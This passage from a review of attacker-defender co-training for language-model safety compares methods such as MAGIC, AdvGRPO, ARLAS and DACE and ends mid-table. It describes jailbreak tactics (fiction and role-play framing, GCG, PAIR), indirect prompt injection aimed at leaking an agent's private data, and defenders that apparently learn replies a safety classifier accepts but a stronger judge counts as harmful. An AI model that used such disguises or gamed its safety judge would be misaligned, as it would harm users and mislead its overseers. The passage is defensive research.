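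The paper's appendix narrows this claim. The theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches one. It also covers only attackers in an allowed set, which Liu and colleagues call C_A.

### From safe on average to safe every time

Language models sample their replies, so the same prompt can get a safe reply one time and an unsafe one the next. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that Theorem 1 therefore guarantees safety only on average.

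Suppose the equilibrium attacker sends a prompt on which the defender can earn a reward of at most 0. On another prompt, 60% of the defender's replies are safe and helpful, worth 1 each, and 40% are unsafe, worth −1 each. The average reward there is 0.2, so the attacker would do worse by switching to that prompt. The two strategies still form a Nash equilibrium, even though 40% of the replies to the second prompt are unsafe.

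Wen and colleagues rule this out by treating the game as sequential. The attacker moves first, and the defender must play a best response to every prompt it could receive, including those the attacker never sends. This is called a *subgame perfect equilibrium*. If the defender sometimes gave a reply worth less than the best one available, it could raise its average payoff by always giving the best one. Refusing is always available and worth at least 0, so every reply the defender might give is worth at least 0 and therefore safe.

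This stronger conclusion rests on a stronger premise, which is that the defender, by definition, replies optimally to every prompt. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the attacker. An ordinary language model can't meet this premise exactly, because it gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including unsafe text.

### What MAGIC does in practice

MAGIC trains an attacker and a defender with separate weights. The attacker first learns from examples, including 8,800 harmful prompts that use 20 kinds of disguise, with reasoning added by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models then take turns training, each for 15 steps against a frozen version of the other. Qwen3Guard is the judge.

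MAGIC reduced Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts from 70.1% to 19.8%, compared with 44.2% for the published Self-RedTeam model. The MAGIC defender still answered 96.8% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. Helpfulness fell more on Qwen2.5-14B, whose AlpacaEval score dropped from 38.1 to 31.0.

Wen and colleagues also tested the 7B defender against attack methods it hadn't trained with, using GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests on which each attack succeeded.

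| Attack | Original | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 25.6 | 19.4 | 13.4 |
| GCG | 43.9 | 22.5 | 11.3 |
| PAIR | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
| TAP | 63.8 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| AutoDAN | 47.8 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0 | 66.9 | 54.7 |

These gains are useful but far from the theorem's conclusion that no prompt succeeds. On the multi-turn X-Teaming attack, the success rate fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%.

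An ablation also complicates the case for seeking an equilibrium. When the attacker was trained on the examples and then frozen, the defender failed on 12.7% of the disguised WildJailbreak prompts, fewer than under the full method. Letting the attacker keep learning mainly preserved helpfulness. With the full method, the defender answered 94.5% of XSTest's harmless questions and scored 33.2 on AlpacaEval, compared with 81.2% and 23.5 with the frozen attacker.

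### Does training reach an equilibrium?

Wen and colleagues say that computing an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models because there are too many possible prompts and replies. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and instead uses a *local ε-equilibrium*, in which an attacker can gain at most a small amount, ε, by searching the neighborhood of the current conversation. The guarantee covers variations on a known attack, but not an attacker that starts outside that neighborhood.

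Liu and colleagues cite the defender's rate of harmless replies, which settles near 100% during training, as evidence that training gets close enough to an equilibrium. Yet their Qwen2.5-7B model fails on 48.9% of WildJailbreak's disguised prompts. The training rate shows only that the defender does well against its own attacker, while an equilibrium also requires that no other attacker could do better.

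*Exploitability* measures how much a new opponent can gain against a frozen strategy. Nobody can compute it exactly for a language model, but any successful attacker gives a lower bound. The AdvGame attacker's 40.9% success rate against the Self-RedTeam model is one such bound. If the judges are even roughly right, that model was far from an equilibrium.

Stable training curves don't prove that the players have reached an equilibrium either. Wen and colleagues played attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 HarmBench requests. The attacker improved early on and then stopped finding better attacks, which they interpret as the game reaching an equilibrium. *GARIP* (2026) shows that learning can also stop well short of an equilibrium, though in zero-sum games that are tiny compared with language. When the algorithm pulled the players too strongly toward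 a running average of their past strategies, play froze at an exploitability of about 0.1. Without the pull, the underlying algorithm came within about 10⁻⁷ of the equilibrium.

The theory of this kind of training is also unfinished. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes two of the Self-RedTeam researchers, lists convergence guarantees for multi-turn self-play as future work.

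### What the reward counts as safe

The proof needs a reward that is negative for every unsafe reply and at least 0 for every safe one. Liu and colleagues' actual reward can break this rule because it adds a refusal term of ±r₂ to a harm term of ±r₁.

| Defender's reply | Harmful prompt | Benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | r₁ + r₂ | r₁ − r₂ |
| Harmless answer | r₁ − r₂ | r₁ + r₂ |
| Harmful answer | −r₁ − r₂ | −r₁ + r₂ |

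The rule holds only if r₁ is larger than r₂. If they are equal, a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge labels benign earns 0, the same as refusing, so it would count as safe under the theorem. This case matters for new attackers because a good disguise makes a judge label a harmful prompt benign. MAGIC sets the two amounts to 1 and 0.5, which avoids the problem.

Self-RedTeam's formatting and revision rewards aren't part of the zero-sum payoff. Liu and colleagues handle them by redefining the game so that both players must obey the formatting and revision rules, then treating the rewards as soft penalties that approximate those rules. The approximation becomes exact as the penalties grow without limit, and its error is bounded when they are large but finite. Liu and colleagues don't calculate that error for their own settings.

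The redefined game also has a technical flaw. Its rules forbid the defender from refusing benign prompts, but step 1 of the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything. This is simple to fix when r₁ is larger than r₂, because refusing then earns a positive reward on every prompt. The rule can be dropped, and the payoff alone can discourage refusing benign prompts.

The penalty for drifting from the original model is a further departure from the theorem. Paulus and colleagues derive the ideal defender under such a penalty:

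π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R / β)

In this formula, π_ref is the original model, R is the reward for reply y to prompt x, and β is the strength of the penalty. An unsafe reply that the original model might have given keeps some probability, so perfect safety is impossible even in theory. But with AdvGame's β of 0.1 and a reward gap of 1 between a safe and an unsafe reply, the odds of the unsafe one fall by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the penalty can't explain failure rates of 20% or 50%.

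Errors by the judge are probably more important. The attacker's reward comes from the same judge, so training gives it no reason to look for harmful replies that the judge misses. An attacker from outside training may find them.

Liu and colleagues argue that their gains don't depend on the training judge, partly because the model also improved on four benchmarks with predefined labels. One of these is DAN, but Paulus and colleagues found no improvement there when they retested Qwen2.5-7B. Wen and colleagues also retested the published model, using Qwen3Guard as the judge, and measured failure rates of 32.7% before training and 32.3% after. The improvement on DAN therefore looks fragile.

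MAGIC's own results suggest a similar problem. On plain HarmBench requests, the original Qwen2.5-7B has a failure rate of 25.0% when judged by Qwen3Guard and 25.6% when judged by GPT-4o. After MAGIC training, the rates are 1.9% and 13.4%. The Self-RedTeam model shows a similar gap, 4.7% against 19.4%, although it was trained with a different judge, WildGuard. Both defenders may have learned to give replies that safety classifiers accept but GPT-4o counts as failures. The two evaluations may also have used different settings, so this evidence is only suggestive.

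Any judge that scores one reply at a time will be unable to detect some harms. La Malfa and colleagues study conversations in which every reply is harmless by itself but the conversation as a whole is harmful. Self-RedTeam's game ends after one reply, so Theorem 1 wouldn't cover a multi-turn attack such as X-Teaming even with perfect training and a perfect judge.

La Malfa and colleagues also prove that if a game contains only malicious prompts, always refusing is an equilibrium strategy. Reaching an equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee a useful defender, which is why the benign prompts in Self-RedTeam and MAGIC matter.

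### When the attacker can't write every prompt

Even if training reaches an exact equilibrium and the judge is always right, the defender can still fail against a new attacker. In an invented example, the training attacker can produce two kinds of attack, A and B, and an attacker from another model family can also produce a third, C. Training selects one of two defenders, X and Y, each scored by the share of attacks it handles safely.

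| Defender | A | B | C | Worst of A and B | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the training game, where the attacker can use only A and B, X is the right choice because its worst score is 0.9 and Y's is 0.8. Once C is available, an attacker facing X will always use C and succeed 80% of the time. Y is the best defender in the full game, and mixing it with X doesn't help because any share given to X lowers the score on C.

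More training wouldn't fix this, since X is already the exact solution of the game it was trained on. The attack success rate during training would misleadingly favor X, at 10% versus 20% for Y. If a fraction q of real attacks are of type C, X averages 0.9 − 0.7q, which beats Y's 0.8 only if q is below 1/7. An attacker that adapts to the defender will use C more often than that.

Sometimes both defenders are equally good solutions to the training game. If Y also scored 0.9 on A and B, something other than the game would determine which one training produces. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) studies this in five small games with known solutions. The reference strategy, toward which the algorithm pulls the players, determines which equilibrium they reach. The choice makes almost no difference against an optimal opponent, but it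 matters against fixed opponents that aren't playing an equilibrium strategy. For a language model, the reference is usually the original model, so the original model's behavior may determine how the trained defender handles attacks that never came up in training.

In their theory for AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues first consider an ideal "tabular" defender, which can set its reply to each prompt independently. Its best reply to a prompt is the same whoever sent it, so this defender doesn't depend on the attacker. But they train a neural network, whose loss averages only over prompts that the training attacker samples. The network's behavior on other prompts depends on how it generalizes from those, which the equilibrium argument doesn't cover.

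The ideal defender has another advantage over the network, because its entry also depends on the original seed and whether that seed was harmful. The network receives only the rewritten prompt and has to infer the intent. This is harder when an attacker from another family disguises intent better than the training attacker did, even if its requests are the same.

Attacks outside the training attacker's range don't always succeed, however. AdvGame, which trains only on readable attacks, left its Qwen defender weaker against GCG than against PAIR or TAP. MAGIC's attacker doesn't use GCG's method either, yet its defender improved most against GCG, where successful attacks fell by 74%, compared with 43% for PAIR. The comparison is rough because the two teams ran GCG separately, and it succeeded much more often against the original model in Paulus and colleagues' tests.

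The range of prompts also depends on how the attacker was prepared. Wen and colleagues report that their attacker's exploration is highly sensitive to the examples it first learns from and to the model's capacity. Two teams could therefore run the same game, both reach an equilibrium, and get guarantees that cover different attacks.

Whether the guarantee covers an unseen attacker depends on the prompts it writes, not its model family. An exact equilibrium with an accurate judge would cover any prompt the training attacker could have written. For other prompts, only testing can show whether the defender is safe. A useful test would freeze the defender and train two new attackers against it, one from the training attacker's family and one from another family. If the first succeeds, training stopped short of an equilibrium. If only the second succeeds, the likelier problem is that the training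 attacker's range of prompts was too narrow. Self-RedTeam's Qwen model already loses to a new attacker from its own family, so failures against other families don't yet show that the change of family caused them.

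## How models overfit to the opponents they trained with

A model *overfits* to its opponents when it learns to handle their particular behavior instead of the general task. In attacker-defender co-training, both sides can do this. The attacker settles on a few tactics that work, and the defender learns to stop little besides those tactics. Researchers saw the same problem in games years before anyone trained language models this way.

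### Overfitting to opponents in games

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much agents depend on the partner they trained with. They trained the same pair of agents five times, changing only the random seed. Then they mixed the pairs, so that the first player from one run met the second player from another. The average scores form a grid called a *joint-policy correlation* matrix, with the original pairs on the diagonal. The loss from meeting a stranger is:

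R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄

Here D̄ is the average score on the diagonal and Ō is the average of all the other entries.

In a laser-tag game on a small map, agents that had trained together averaged 30.44 points, while pairs from separate training runs averaged 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. The loss was 71.7% on another map but only 0.3% in an apple-gathering game, so its size depends heavily on the game. The separate runs used the same algorithm and the same game, and differed only in random seed.

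The formula also works for safety if the score is the share of attacks a defender resists. A defender that resists 96% of attacks from its own training partner and 69% from attackers in other runs has a loss of (96 − 69) / 96, or 28%.

Partners in mixed pairs aren't trying to exploit each other, so pairing them is a mild test. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) ran a harsher one in *Adversarial Policies*. They froze the policies of simulated robots that had learned by self-play to wrestle, kick and run, then trained a new opponent against each. The new opponents needed less than 3% as much training as the robots they beat. In a game where a runner has to get past a blocker, the adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up, while a normal blocker won 47%. The adversarial blocker's odd movements put the runner in situations that self-play had never produced. Retraining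 the runner against this blocker protected it from that one opponent, but repeating the attack produced a new blocker that beat it.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play. The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It played Go poorly but won by luring KataGo into misjudging large groups of stones arranged in a ring. Human experts learned to use the same tactic without a computer. Versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the weakness.

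Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tried three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained KataGo on hand-made positions containing the trick, trained it in repeated rounds against new adversaries, and replaced its convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some of the defenses stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the same ring trick. The defended programs had evidently learned to recognize examples of the trick without learning to evaluate ring-shaped groups correctly.

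### How a narrow attacker produces a narrow defender

Several teams now train attackers with *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which makes the narrowing easy to follow step by step. The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same harmful request, and the algorithm compares each attack's reward r with the group's:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attacks with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

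Suppose 4 of 16 attacks succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful attack gets a normalized reward of +1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58. If three of the four successes use the same tactic, that tactic gets three quarters of the positive signal, and the next group will probably contain more of it. The reward doesn't depend on whether an attack is new. If all 16 succeed, every normalized reward is zero, so nothing pushes the attacker to try something else.

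The defender trains only on the attacks that its training attacker sends. As one tactic becomes dominant, the defender gets more practice against it and less against everything else. Its success rate against the training attacker rises, but that rate becomes a worse predictor of how it will do against other attackers. If the defender gets good at stopping the dominant tactic, the attacker may switch to others, but the defender still sees only the tactics this attacker uses.

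### AdvGRPO's staged training

A team at Microsoft applied GRPO to both sides. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, introduced the method, AdvGRPO, which trains in stages:

1. The attacker practices writing single messages against a frozen GPT-4.1.
2. To make a multi-turn attacker, training continues from that checkpoint with conversations of up to three turns. The attacker sees each reply before writing its next message, and every turn gets its own reward.
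3. For co-training, the single-message attacker faces an untrained Qwen2.5-7B defender. The two take turns learning for 10 steps each, and half of the defender's requests are harmless.

The first stage matters because stopping weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. An untrained attacker fails almost every time, so the defender's replies all get the same reward, and the defender learns nothing from comparing replies within the group.

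GPT-4.1 also scores the outputs on separate *reward channels*. The attack channel measures how fully the defender's reply fulfills the harmful request. A prompt channel measures whether the attacker's message stays on that request, follows its instructions and reads coherently. The prompt score gives the attacker a training signal while its attacks are still failing. For attackers that reason before writing, a third channel penalizes reasoning that is unfocused or leads the attacker to decide against the task. The defender's reward is one minus the attack score on harmful requests and a helpfulness score on harmless ones.

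Adding the channels directly would let one outweigh another. If the attack scores in a group range from 0 to 1 and the prompt scores only from 0.8 to 0.9, differences in the prompt scores barely affect the total. AdvGRPO therefore uses GDPO, which normalizes each channel within the group before adding them.

The attackers transferred well. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the multi-turn Qwen2.5-14B attacker on three models it had not trained against, using requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

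| Target | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (training target) | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 90.8 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 88.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.3 | 86.0 |

The attacker's success rate drops by at most 9 points from the training target to new model families. Some of the skill was there before training, since the untrained attacker with the same instructions already succeeded on about 60% of requests against GPT-4.1. But removing a model's refusals is not enough to make it a good attacker. An abliterated Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on at most 14.1% of requests.

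### The defender's weakness on DAN

The defender's results are less even. In the table, the first four columns of numbers show attack success rates in percent, and the last shows benign compliance on WildJailbreak.

| Qwen2.5-7B defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Benign answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 99.2 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
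| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 94.4 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 88.8 |

With the 14B attacker, the failure rate falls by three quarters on HarmBench but by only 39% on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the drop on DAN may be smaller because the attacker's range is narrow. Nearly all the attacks they inspected by hand wrapped the request in fiction, whereas DAN relies on role play.

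The researchers tried two existing remedies for the attacker's narrowing to a few tactics. Rewarding the attacker for choosing less predictable words raised the average distance between attacks on the same request slightly, from 0.30 to 0.34, but cut attack success from 83.9% to 73.4%. Rebalancing the training signal between words that make the attacker more predictable and words that make it less predictable left both distance and attack success almost unchanged. With both remedies, the wording varied more than the tactic. They also stopped co-training once the attack reward leveled off, because continuing would risk fitting the defender to the attacker's few tactics.

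The larger attacker seems to produce a more robust defender, but the comparison uses only one run of each. The 10.5-point difference on WildJailbreak is about twice the spread between repeated runs of the full method, while the 1.7-point difference on DAN is well within it. The defender trained against the 14B attacker also answered fewer harmless prompts, 88.8% compared with 95.6%, so some of its extra safety may come from general caution.

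The ablation is more careful. It removes one component at a time, runs each variant three times, and gives the mean and standard deviation of the attack success rate.

| Variant | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
| Channels added without separate normalization | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 |
| Sides alternate every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |
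| Attacker starts untrained | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |

The full method has the lowest average everywhere, and its helpfulness is about the same as the other variants'. With three runs and standard deviations of about 15 points, one bad run could account for much of the difference on WildJailbreak. Results on DAN stay between 22.9% and 29.4% whichever component is missing, so none of these components explains the weakness there.

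### Why two papers disagree about Self-RedTeam on DAN

The table above gives Self-RedTeam a failure rate of 36.6% on DAN, but Liu and colleagues reported 22.2% for the same model. The higher figure comes from Bullwinkel and colleagues, who took their Self-RedTeam and AdvGame numbers from the AdvGame paper. That paper's retest gave 36.3%, so the extra 0.3 points may be a copying error.

Paulus and colleagues changed the standard test suite by using GPT-4o as the judge and asking it whether a reply was harmful instead of whether it was a refusal. A defender that learned to refuse where it had previously given an evasive but harmless reply would improve on a refusal measure but not on a harm measure. This explanation for the mismatch is plausible but unconfirmed. Wen and colleagues' retest with a different judge also found no improvement on DAN, which suggests that the test settings may matter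 too.

The mismatch affects comparisons between AdvGRPO and other methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues scored their own models with each benchmark's recommended classifier, so their table mixes two ways of measuring. Their figure for the untrained model on DAN, 39.3%, is almost the same as Liu and colleagues' 39.0%. If the two teams measured DAN the same way, the comparable figure for Self-RedTeam is 22.2%, and AdvGRPO's 24.0% is no better. AdvGRPO and AdvGame tie at 4.7% on HarmBench, but the tie is misleading because the untrained model fails 18.8% of the time under the measurement used for AdvGRPO and 31.6% under the one used for AdvGame. AdvGRPO therefore reduces failures by 75% and AdvGame by 85%.

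### When the attacks narrow during training

Two follow-up studies, also from Microsoft, measured narrowing during co-training. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-14B attacker against a Phi-4-mini defender in three separate runs. Each round updated the attacker twice and the defender once. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and its reward depended only on whether an attack succeeded.

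To measure diversity, Tava converted each attack into a vector that represents its meaning and calculated the average distance between attacks on the same request. *Attack diversity retention* (ADR) compares this with the untrained attacker:

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

Here d_b(u) is the average distance between attacks on request b after u updates, and the sums run over the test requests. An ADR of 0.75 means that a quarter of the original spread is gone.

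Diversity (ADR) first rose in two of the three runs, to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level. It first fell below 0.75 after 10 to 12 updates, and stayed clearly below only from about update 20. After 12 rounds (24 updates), it was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. Over the same period, the share of test requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%, so a team that tracked only the success rate would have missed the loss of diversity.

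Part of the drop comes from length, because the attacks became longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar vectors. Comparing attacks of similar length gives an ADR of 0.68 to 0.72. Tava stopped training partly for budget reasons, but had already seen the measurements drop, so the confidence intervals are somewhat optimistic.

Framing the request as fiction or a hypothetical also became more common, rising from 14.4% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63.2% in the last three. In one run it reached only 32%, with three other tactics making up most of the rest, but ADR still fell to 0.63. An attacker can therefore become repetitive within each tactic even when its mix of tactics is varied.

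### What drives the narrowing

In a second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) used the same two models to investigate where in the training loop the narrowing starts. Tava compared ordinary co-training with two variants, one with a frozen defender and one with an attacker that learns at half speed.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
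|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 attacker updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 attacker updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attacks that succeed after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

When the defender also learns, the attacks still narrow, but about six updates later. This partly agrees with Self-RedTeam, whose attacker converged on a few dominant patterns against a fixed defender and stayed more varied in self-play. But Tava's defender learned little in each round, with about 12 optimization steps, and more than half of the training attacks still succeeded against it at the end. A defender that adapts faster might keep the attacker more varied.

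The records suggest that the success-only reward is the most likely cause. In all 72 attacker updates of the first study, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. In the second study, attacks that closely resembled an earlier success were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. This advantage was about the same with a frozen defender, so it doesn't depend on the defender changing. The reward then amplifies the advantage because it reinforces successful attacks but not variety.

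Tava found little support for the other explanations. Each update used at most 512 randomly chosen attacks, but these were about as varied as the rest. Unusually large updates weren't necessary either, since the half-speed attacker had only small ones and still lost 29% of its diversity. The causal link remains untested. A direct test would need to change the reward or measure how each update changes the probability of a fixed set of attacks.

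The co-trained run also shows how the attacker's habits affect the defender's training. Over the first six rounds, hypothetical framing grew from 16% to 56% of the attacks in the defender's training examples. In the last four updates, 83% to 88% of the attacker's messages began with the same four words. Attacks with other openings still succeeded 52% of the time late in the run, compared with 62% for the common opening, but the attacker had almost stopped writing them, so the defender had little chance to learn from them.

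### How far these results generalize

Both of Tava's studies use one pair of fairly small models, single-message attacks, 26 test requests and one automatic judge. The second study has only one run per condition. Its co-trained and frozen-defender runs had identical settings for the first two updates, yet their ADR already differed by 0.16 by then. That is less than the 0.40 difference after 12 updates, but enough to make the six-update delay uncertain. The narrowing is better supported, because it also appeared in AdvGRPO, where the attacker trained against GPT-4.1 and had a richer reward, and in Self-RedTeam's attacker-only run, which used a different algorithm. None of this shows how much a frontier model or an attacker that plans over many turns would narrow.

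The second half of the loop, in which a narrow attacker leaves the defender narrow, has much weaker support. Tava measured the attackers' diversity but didn't test the defenders against attacks from outside the run. Some of the evidence fits AdvGRPO's explanation of its DAN result. In Tava's first study, only 3.9% of successful attacks early in training and 2.2% late in training used role play, the tactic DAN relies on. A defender trained on that mix would rarely practice against anything like DAN.

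The GRPO version of AdvGame is also weak on DAN, failing on 31.7% of prompts with Qwen, compared with 10.3% for the main version. But Paulus and colleagues changed how the judge gives rewards in that version and found its training unstable, so narrowing isn't the only possible cause. On Llama, the GRPO version failed on 0.3% of DAN prompts, but it answered only 45.6% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, so its low failure rate may come largely from refusing more.

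AgentSafeEvo's defenders are a partial counterexample to this overfitting. They didn't forget early attacks as training went on, but all of their attackers came from one run. A direct test would train several defenders against attacker pools that are equally strong but differ in diversity, then compare the defenders on attacks none of them saw in training.

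## Training against a varied pool of opponents

A defender trained against one narrow attacker may learn to stop little besides the tactics that attacker uses most. Researchers have tried two ways to prevent this. One is to train the defender against several attackers, so that it sees more tactics directly. The other is to train the attacker against several defenders, so that no single tactic works on all of them and the attacker has to learn more. OpenAI took the second approach with GPT-Red, which it describes as the largest documented safety training run.

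### What a pool can vary

The simplest thing to vary is the number of opponents. They can also come from different model families or use different tactics, such as fiction or role play. Some can be *checkpoints*, copies of an opponent saved earlier in training. Opponents can also differ in strength. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that defenders resisted fewer attacks as the attacking model became more capable, from Gemini 3.6 Flash up to Gemini 4 Argon.

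In each round, the training algorithm draws an opponent from the pool. If it draws opponent k with probability w_k, and that opponent uses tactic t in a share p_k(t) of its attacks, then the share of tactic t in the defender's training is:

m(t) = Σ w_k p_k(t)

If ten attackers each use role play 1% of the time and the algorithm picks among them at random, the defender meets about 100 role-play attacks in 10,000 rounds. Adding ten more such attackers leaves that number at 100. Replacing one of the original ten with an attacker that uses role play 80% of the time raises it to about 890. These numbers are invented, but they show why a pool's coverage matters more than its size. A larger pool also leaves fewer rounds for each opponent. In 10,000 rounds, ten opponents get 1,000 rounds each, while a hundred get only 100 each.

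A defender has to cope with the environment as well as the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, which trains agents for laser tag and car racing against a population of opponents. For each opponent, it keeps a list of the environments where the agent has the most *regret*, the estimated gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. The opponent and the environment that are hardest on average don't necessarily make the hardest pair, so MAESTRO samples the two together. GPT-5.5's failures under an adaptive attack combined with a biomedical scaffold are a similar case.

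### Keeping earlier attackers in the pool

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, worry that as an attacker changes tactics, the defender will forget old ones that the attacker may use again. Their method, ARLAS, saves every version of the attacker and keeps training the defender against all of them. Fictitious Co-Play, a method for cooperative games, uses saved checkpoints in a similar way.

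ARLAS trains a web-browsing agent against *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page the agent reads. The agent holds made-up private data, such as a password. If it leaks any of this data, the attacker gets +1 and the agent gets −1. If it completes its task without leaking any data, the agent gets +1 and the attacker gets −1. If it does neither, both get −1, so the agent gains nothing by stalling.

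For each episode, ARLAS picks the agent's opponent uniformly at random from all the attacker checkpoints so far, so by the fifteenth iteration the newest attacker plays in only about one episode in fifteen. The attacker, however, trains only against the latest agent, because it could beat older agents with attacks that no longer work against the latest one.

Wang and colleagues compared training against the whole population of attackers with training against only the latest one, using Gemma 3 12B and web tasks that the agents hadn't trained on. Against the final ARLAS attacker, the untrained agent leaked data in 55% of episodes, the agent trained against only the latest attacker in 41%, and the agent trained against the whole population in 34%. Averaged over all the attackers in the comparison, the rates were 19%, 15% and 12%, respectively.

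This comparison favors ARLAS, since its agent had practiced against earlier versions of the strongest test attacker. AgentDojo, which neither agent trained on, is a fairer test. The attack success rate there was 6.3% for the untrained agent, 6.6% after training against only the latest attacker, and 5.4% after training against the population. SPAG, an older method that Wang and colleagues adapted as a baseline, also reached 5.4% without a population, although they conclude that the population is critical for generalization.

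The results on a second model, Qwen3 14B, are weaker still. On AgentDojo, attack success fell only from 1.6% to 1.4%. Against the final attacker from its own training, the trained agent leaked data in 17% of episodes, compared with 12% for the untrained one. So training against a population of attackers doesn't guarantee that the defender can resist the newest one.

Wang and colleagues also report that the attacks became more diverse during training, whereas Tava found that co-trained attackers produced a narrower range of attacks over time. The findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues measure the spread of all the attacks from every checkpoint so far, which can grow even if each new attacker is more repetitive than the last. The defender trains on that whole collection, so saving old attackers can offset some of the narrowing without preventing it.

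### Rewarding attacks that fill gaps

Earlier checkpoints can only add tactics that the attacker has already found. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan's thesis also covers, searches for new ones. It keeps an archive of prompts in a grid, with one cell for each combination of features, such as a type of harm and a style of attack. A language model rewrites a prompt from the archive, and a judge compares the result with the prompt already in the matching cell and keeps the more effective one. A mediocre prompt in a rare style can stay in the archive because it is compared only with prompts for the same cell. Developers have used Rainbow Teaming to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

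Rainbow Teaming searches for attacks on a fixed model, so its archive, a grid of attacks, goes out of date as the defender learns. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which builds on MAGIC, puts a similar grid inside a co-training loop. The grid combines 12 categories of harm with Rainbow Teaming's 10 attack styles, for 120 cells.

DACE's attacker gets its usual reward for beating the defender plus a bonus for spreading out:

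R_div = max(0, [H(p after the attack) − H(p before)] / [largest possible gain in H])

Here p is the distribution of archived attacks over the 120 cells and H is its entropy, which is highest when the attacks are spread evenly. An attack in the emptiest cell gets a bonus of 1, and one in an overcrowded cell gets 0. Without the division, the bonus would shrink toward zero as the archive grew. Failed attacks get half the bonus, so the attacker still gets some reward for exploring cells where it hasn't yet succeeded.

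The defender trains on a mixture of new attacks and old ones from the archive. For each archived attack, DACE keeps a count of successes s and failures f, and estimates the threat as a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, with mean (1 + s) / (2 + s + f). An attack that succeeded once in one try has a mean of 0.67, and one that succeeded 20 times in 30 has a mean of 0.66, but the first estimate is much less certain. The algorithm chooses which attacks to replay by *Thompson sampling*, which means it draws a random number from each attack's distribution and takes the attacks with the highest draws. It usually picks attacks known to be dangerous but sometimes rechecks uncertain ones. The counts also shrink by 10% each round, because older results are weaker evidence about the current defender.

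In the last 15 training steps, DACE's attacker used 88% of the cells and MAGIC's used 46%, but their entropies were similar, at 3.46 and 3.38. These correspond to effective numbers of cells (e^H) of about 32 and 29. DACE's attacker visited many more cells but still concentrated on a few. The replay archive was far more even, with an effective number of about 74, so much of the variety in the defender's training probably came from replaying old attacks. The comparison between the two attackers is rough because DACE's attacker labels its own attacks, whereas Yu and colleagues had to label MAGIC's afterwards.

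They then tested the attackers on models from outside the training loop. The table shows each attacker's success rate, in percent, when it rewrote 600 harmful requests. The last two columns give results against the defenders from MAGIC's and DACE's own training.

| Attacker | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | MAGIC defender | DACE defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
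| Untrained | 24.7 | 37.3 | 25.0 | 46.8 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
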